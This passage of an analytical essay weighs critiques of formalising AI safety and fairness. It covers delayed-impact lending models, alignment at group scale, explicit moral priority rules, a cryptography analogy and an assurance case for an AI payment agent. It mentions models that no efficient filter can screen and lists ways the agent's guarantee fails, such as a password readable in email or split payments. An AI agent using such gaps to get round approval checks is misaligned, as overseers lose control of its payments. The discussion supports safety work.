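Another objection to formalisation comes from value pluralism. Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If so, no single scale can rank every outcome correctly. A designer could leave some outcomes unranked, but Spizzirri replies that a system that acts must still choose one. A human judge must also choose, so the difficulty comes from having to act, not from writing the rule down. Many guarantees also need no ranking. For example, a ban on unauthorised payments rules out some options without ranking the rest.

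The frame problem is the most worrying of the three for advanced AI, because a widely used system changes the world that its specification describes. Suppose developers train an assistant to obtain users' consent, which the specification defines as explicit approval. Over time, users come to trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still meets its specification, but approval is no longer good evidence of a free choice, and retraining on more approvals would not help. Other properties are less exposed to this problem. For example, AI's effects on society do not change whether decompressing a file returns the original.

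Spizzirri adds that each problem blocks the solution to the others. For example, weighing conflicting values requires moral grounds that data cannot supply, and any weighting goes out of date. This is a serious obstacle to putting *all* human values into one formula. But Spizzirri calls the result a ceiling, says existing methods have great practical value, and accepts that partial specifications, revised over time, may work. The argument therefore counts against a company's claim that its model's constitution captures human values, but not against a company's proof that its servers keep customers' data apart.

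Spizzirri would prefer AI systems to develop values through interaction, as children do, but concedes that checking such values would be at least as hard as checking specified ones.

### How a fairness rule can harm the group it protects

The remaining worry is that a system can have exactly the property its designers wanted and still do harm later. The best-known demonstration is *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), which models what happens to borrowers after a bank adopts a fairness rule.

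In their model, each applicant has a probability p of repaying. In their main simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so the average change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

This is positive when p is above two thirds. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If it earns one unit on a repaid loan, its average gain is

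p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

which is positive only when p is above 80%. The bank therefore refuses some people whom a loan would help on average, but it never lends to people whom a loan would hurt on average.

Now suppose the bank must lend to the same share of each group. Here are invented figures for 900 applicants from Group 1 and 100 from Group 2.

| Chance of repaying | Group 1 | Group 2 | Bank's average gain per loan | Average change in borrower's score |
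|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 720 | 20 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 0 | 20 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 180 | 60 | −1.5 | −37.5 |

Without the rule, the bank lends only to people with a 90% chance of repaying, who make up 80% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2. Group 2's average score rises by 10.5 points. To comply with the rule, the bank could cut Group 1's lending rate to 20%, for a profit of 100 units, or raise Group 2's to 80%, for a profit of 300. It chooses the second option and so lends to 40 people who have only a 50% chance of repaying. Group 2's average score then falls by 3 points.

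The outcome depends on the relative size of the groups. With the same mix of applicants in each, Group 2's score falls if the group makes up less than a quarter of all applicants. If it makes up between a quarter and a half, the bank lends to 40% of each group, and Group 2 gains 12 points, the most it can. If it makes up more than half, the bank cuts Group 1's rate to 20% and Group 2 is no better off than before.

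Liu and colleagues proved that two lending rules, equal lending rates across groups and equal lending rates among people who would repay, can each raise a group's average credit score, lower it or leave it unchanged. They then ran the model on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates lowered Black borrowers' average score, but equal rates among people who would repay did not. When a default cost ten times as much, neither rule lowered it, because the bank then needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even and so lends less to everyone.

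The model covers a single round of lending, measures a group's welfare by its average credit score, and assumes that refusing a loan does no harm. Fairness rules help more often if a bank underestimates how many people in a group would repay.

These results show that equal lending need not benefit the disadvantaged group, but finding that flaw required a formal model, which can also be used to fix it. Liu and colleagues propose choosing the lending rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to the 20 people in Group 2 who have a 70% chance of repaying. That would raise the group's gain from 10.5 to 12 points and cost the bank 10 of its 370 units of profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) goes further by requiring a trained model to satisfy a constraint on its later effect on people. Both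 methods require knowing how a loan affects a borrower, which is much harder to find out than how many loans each group received.

Delayed effects can also favour fairness. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) let applicants return with the scores the first round gave them. They compared policies that put weights from 0 to 1 on reducing the rejection rate of the worse-off group. In one simulation with the same source of credit data, for every weight below about 0.19, some fairer policy did at least as well for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. When the policies instead aimed to equalise rejection rates, they also cut lending to white applicants, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

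Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender's accuracy can improve because its loans have hurt people. Suppose someone with a 45% chance of repaying gets a loan and defaults, which lowers their chance to 5%. Refusing them next time would then be a mistake 5% of the time instead of 45%. In a simulation where scores could only fall, the lender's accuracy rose as Black applicants became less likely to repay.

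### From aligned systems to a safe society

Großmann applies this kind of worry to AI alignment in general and argues that success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Systems that behave well individually can behave badly as a group, and a well-behaved group can still do harm once it interacts with people and institutions. Systemic rejection in hiring fits this pattern, since every employer can pass its own fairness test while they all reject the same applicants.

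Predictive policing is another example. Suppose two districts have equal crime, and each day the police patrol the one with more recorded crime. If one district starts with 11 recorded crimes and the other with 10, the patrol will always go to the first, and every new record will come from there. The gap will keep growing even though each record is accurate. Großmann cites a 2018 study by Danielle Ensign and colleagues that found such runaway feedback loops in a more realistic model.

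Harm can also come from scale alone. An assistant that helps someone write an objection to a building project does nothing wrong, but if it helps 100,000 people do so in a week, the planning office may be unable to read the objections. Rare failures also add up. A system that fails once per million conversations will fail 50 times a day if it holds 50 million conversations daily.

The experimental evidence that alignment disappears when agents work together is weaker. In one study that Großmann describes, organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, even though developers had trained the underlying models to follow written principles. As Großmann acknowledges, none of these studies showed that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Working together may only have revealed faults that the agents already had.

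Some guarantees do combine, including differential privacy and proofs of software built to a shared specification, because researchers designed them to. Großmann's claim is more convincing for a goal as broad as alignment with human values, which has no rule for adding up the risks. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow objectives under restricted conditions, but objects to treating alignment as a problem that can be solved once and for all. Instead, Großmann proposes to keep monitoring AI's effects on society and to have developers and affected institutions respond together when harm appears.

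### Bringing hidden choices into the open

*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) accepts much of the criticism of technical fixes but argues that computing can still help, for example by diagnosing social problems. When Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured the accuracy of commercial face-analysis systems, they found much worse results for women and for people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements, and later research and campaigning led several cities to ban police use of facial recognition. The measurements were useful even though nobody had claimed that equal accuracy would make such systems fair. A perfectly accurate system could still make oppressive surveillance worse.

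A diagnostic measure can do damage when it becomes a target, as Abebe and colleagues say happened with the four-fifths rule.

Their other main answer is that formalisation forces people to say what they mean. A vague standard such as "the best interests of the child" leaves the real decision to whoever applies it, often out of sight. A model needs an explicit definition, which others can criticise. Many pretrial tools, for instance, count any missed court date as a risk, including one missed for lack of a bus. The legal concern is with defendants who might flee or hurt someone, and critics could point to the difference because the tools' designers had to write their definition down.

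Even a goal that everyone shares can hide a choice between more specific goals. Suppose an agency has one subsidy to prevent hardship, which would cut either household A's risk from 90% to 80% or household B's from 50% to 20%. An agency that wants the fewest households in hardship should help B, while one that wants to protect the household at greatest risk should help A. Abebe and colleagues cite research showing that two such goals can produce exactly opposite rankings of households.

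But making a definition explicit does not guarantee a public debate about it. Designers tend to include what they already have data on, and a powerful institution may settle the definition privately. Abebe and colleagues accept that using a model at all may be the wrong decision for people whose values are hard to quantify.

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) try to make an AI's moral priorities explicit. Their demonstration program assigns priorities to principles, with protection of life at 100, truthfulness at 50 and privacy at 40. Given two actions, it finds the highest priority at which their numbers of violations differ and prefers the action with fewer. If an attacker asks where someone is, the program prefers a lie, because the truth would endanger a life. If two actions tie, it reports that its principles do not decide between them.

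The rules have some odd consequences. Non-discrimination is a strict rule that overrides every priority, so the program ranks an action that endangers a life above one that discriminates. The program also treats each principle as either violated or not, regardless of degree, so leaking a million medical records is no worse than leaking one. Drechsler and Plump present the list only as an illustration, and these oddities partly support their case, because anyone who reads the rules can find them and propose a change. That is much harder with values encoded in a neural network.

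Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that the program also depends on another component to determine whether an action would, for example, manipulate someone. If that component classifies manipulation as honest advice, the program can reason correctly and still choose a bad action.

### Cryptography as a model for AI safety

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is more optimistic about what formal definitions can achieve. It was founded by the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. The founders want formal definitions to do for AI safety what they did for cryptography, which for a long time consisted of inventing codes, seeing them broken and patching them.

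That changed when researchers found precise definitions of security. In one standard definition, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and must guess which one was encrypted. The encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance. This captures most of what people mean by keeping a message's contents secret, and it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Proofs that a scheme meets the definition usually depend on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. That assumption may be false, but researchers know which guarantees depend on it.

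RESI plans to look for similar definitions of AI safety, build mechanisms that satisfy them, and study whether the guarantees still hold in larger systems of models, people and institutions. It also counts impossibility results as progress. Großmann cites one proved by Goldwasser and five co-authors, who showed how to construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

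The analogy is strongest for goals that resemble secrecy, such as keeping an AI from reading certain files. It is weaker for a goal like "do no harm", because whether advice is harmful often depends on what it says and what the recipient will do with it, while encryption works the same way regardless of either.

### An assurance case for one payment rule

An assurance case sets out the whole argument from evidence to a safety claim, including the steps that no proof covers. Engineers already write them for railways and nuclear plants, and the same method can show how much of a claim about AI rests on mathematics.

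Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and claims that the agent will not cause large losses through improper payments. Its formal guarantee adapts an authorisation rule from *Formal Raising*:

**always (payment above £1,000 → a manager has approved it).**

The company has a machine-checked proof that its payment software obeys this rule. The claim follows from the proof only if all five bridging assumptions hold.

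| Assumption | What must be true | Possible evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Managers can recognise an improper payment | Audits of payments they approved | Forged invoices that look genuine |
| Measurement | "Approved" means a manager saw the true amount and payee | Tests of the approval screen | A screen that shows only the agent's summary |
| Deployment | Every payment goes through the verified software | A check of who can access the bank account | A bank password in an email the agent can read |
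| Coverage | Payments below £1,000 cannot add up to a large loss | A daily limit on total payments | Fifty payments of £990 |
| Response | Managers keep reading the requests | Fake requests planted as a test | Managers who approve everything after months without trouble |

A failure in any row could cause a large loss without violating the theorem. For example, suppose managers see 2,000 requests a year, of which 20 are improper. If they catch 95% of the improper requests, one gets through, but if they become less attentive and catch only 70%, six get through. The proof is still useful, because without it the agent could make large payments with no approval.

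An assurance case can mislead if the company seeking approval chooses all the evidence. The last column helps with this by listing what an outside reviewer should look for.

### Where the sides disagree

These authors mostly agree that a formula cannot capture everything that matters. Spizzirri accepts partial specifications, Großmann accepts narrow guarantees, and Drechsler and Plump deny that they have formalised the correct ethics. Andrus and colleagues say that technical work will always rely on abstraction, and propose training graduate students in something like a legal clinic, where they would work with the people their systems affect.

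One real disagreement is about how formalisation affects public debate. Abebe and colleagues hope that an explicit definition will give people something to contest, while critics fear that debate will narrow to the definition itself. Amsterdam's experience supports both sides, because the Participation Council's objections helped change the welfare-fraud model's inputs but did not stop the pilot. A study of many public agencies could show how often publishing a definition changes policy and how often it changes only the model.

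People also disagree about how much harm better specifications could prevent. Investigators could examine cases where a system with a formal guarantee hurt someone, and record whether the guaranteed property held. If it usually held, better proofs of the same kind would prevent little harm, and the critics would have the stronger case. If it usually failed because some assumption was false, engineers could prevent more harm by checking assumptions.

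Researchers can more easily test whether guarantees carry over to groups. They could start with agents that provably obey a narrow rule, such as never passing on a customer's data, then let hundreds of them work together and see whether the data leak anyway. This would avoid the main weakness of the experiments Großmann cites. For broader values, it is unclear whether anyone can find a definition of safety that remains adequate as AI changes the world. RESI is betting that someone can, but Spizzirri's argument implies that nobody will find one that covers human values as a whole.
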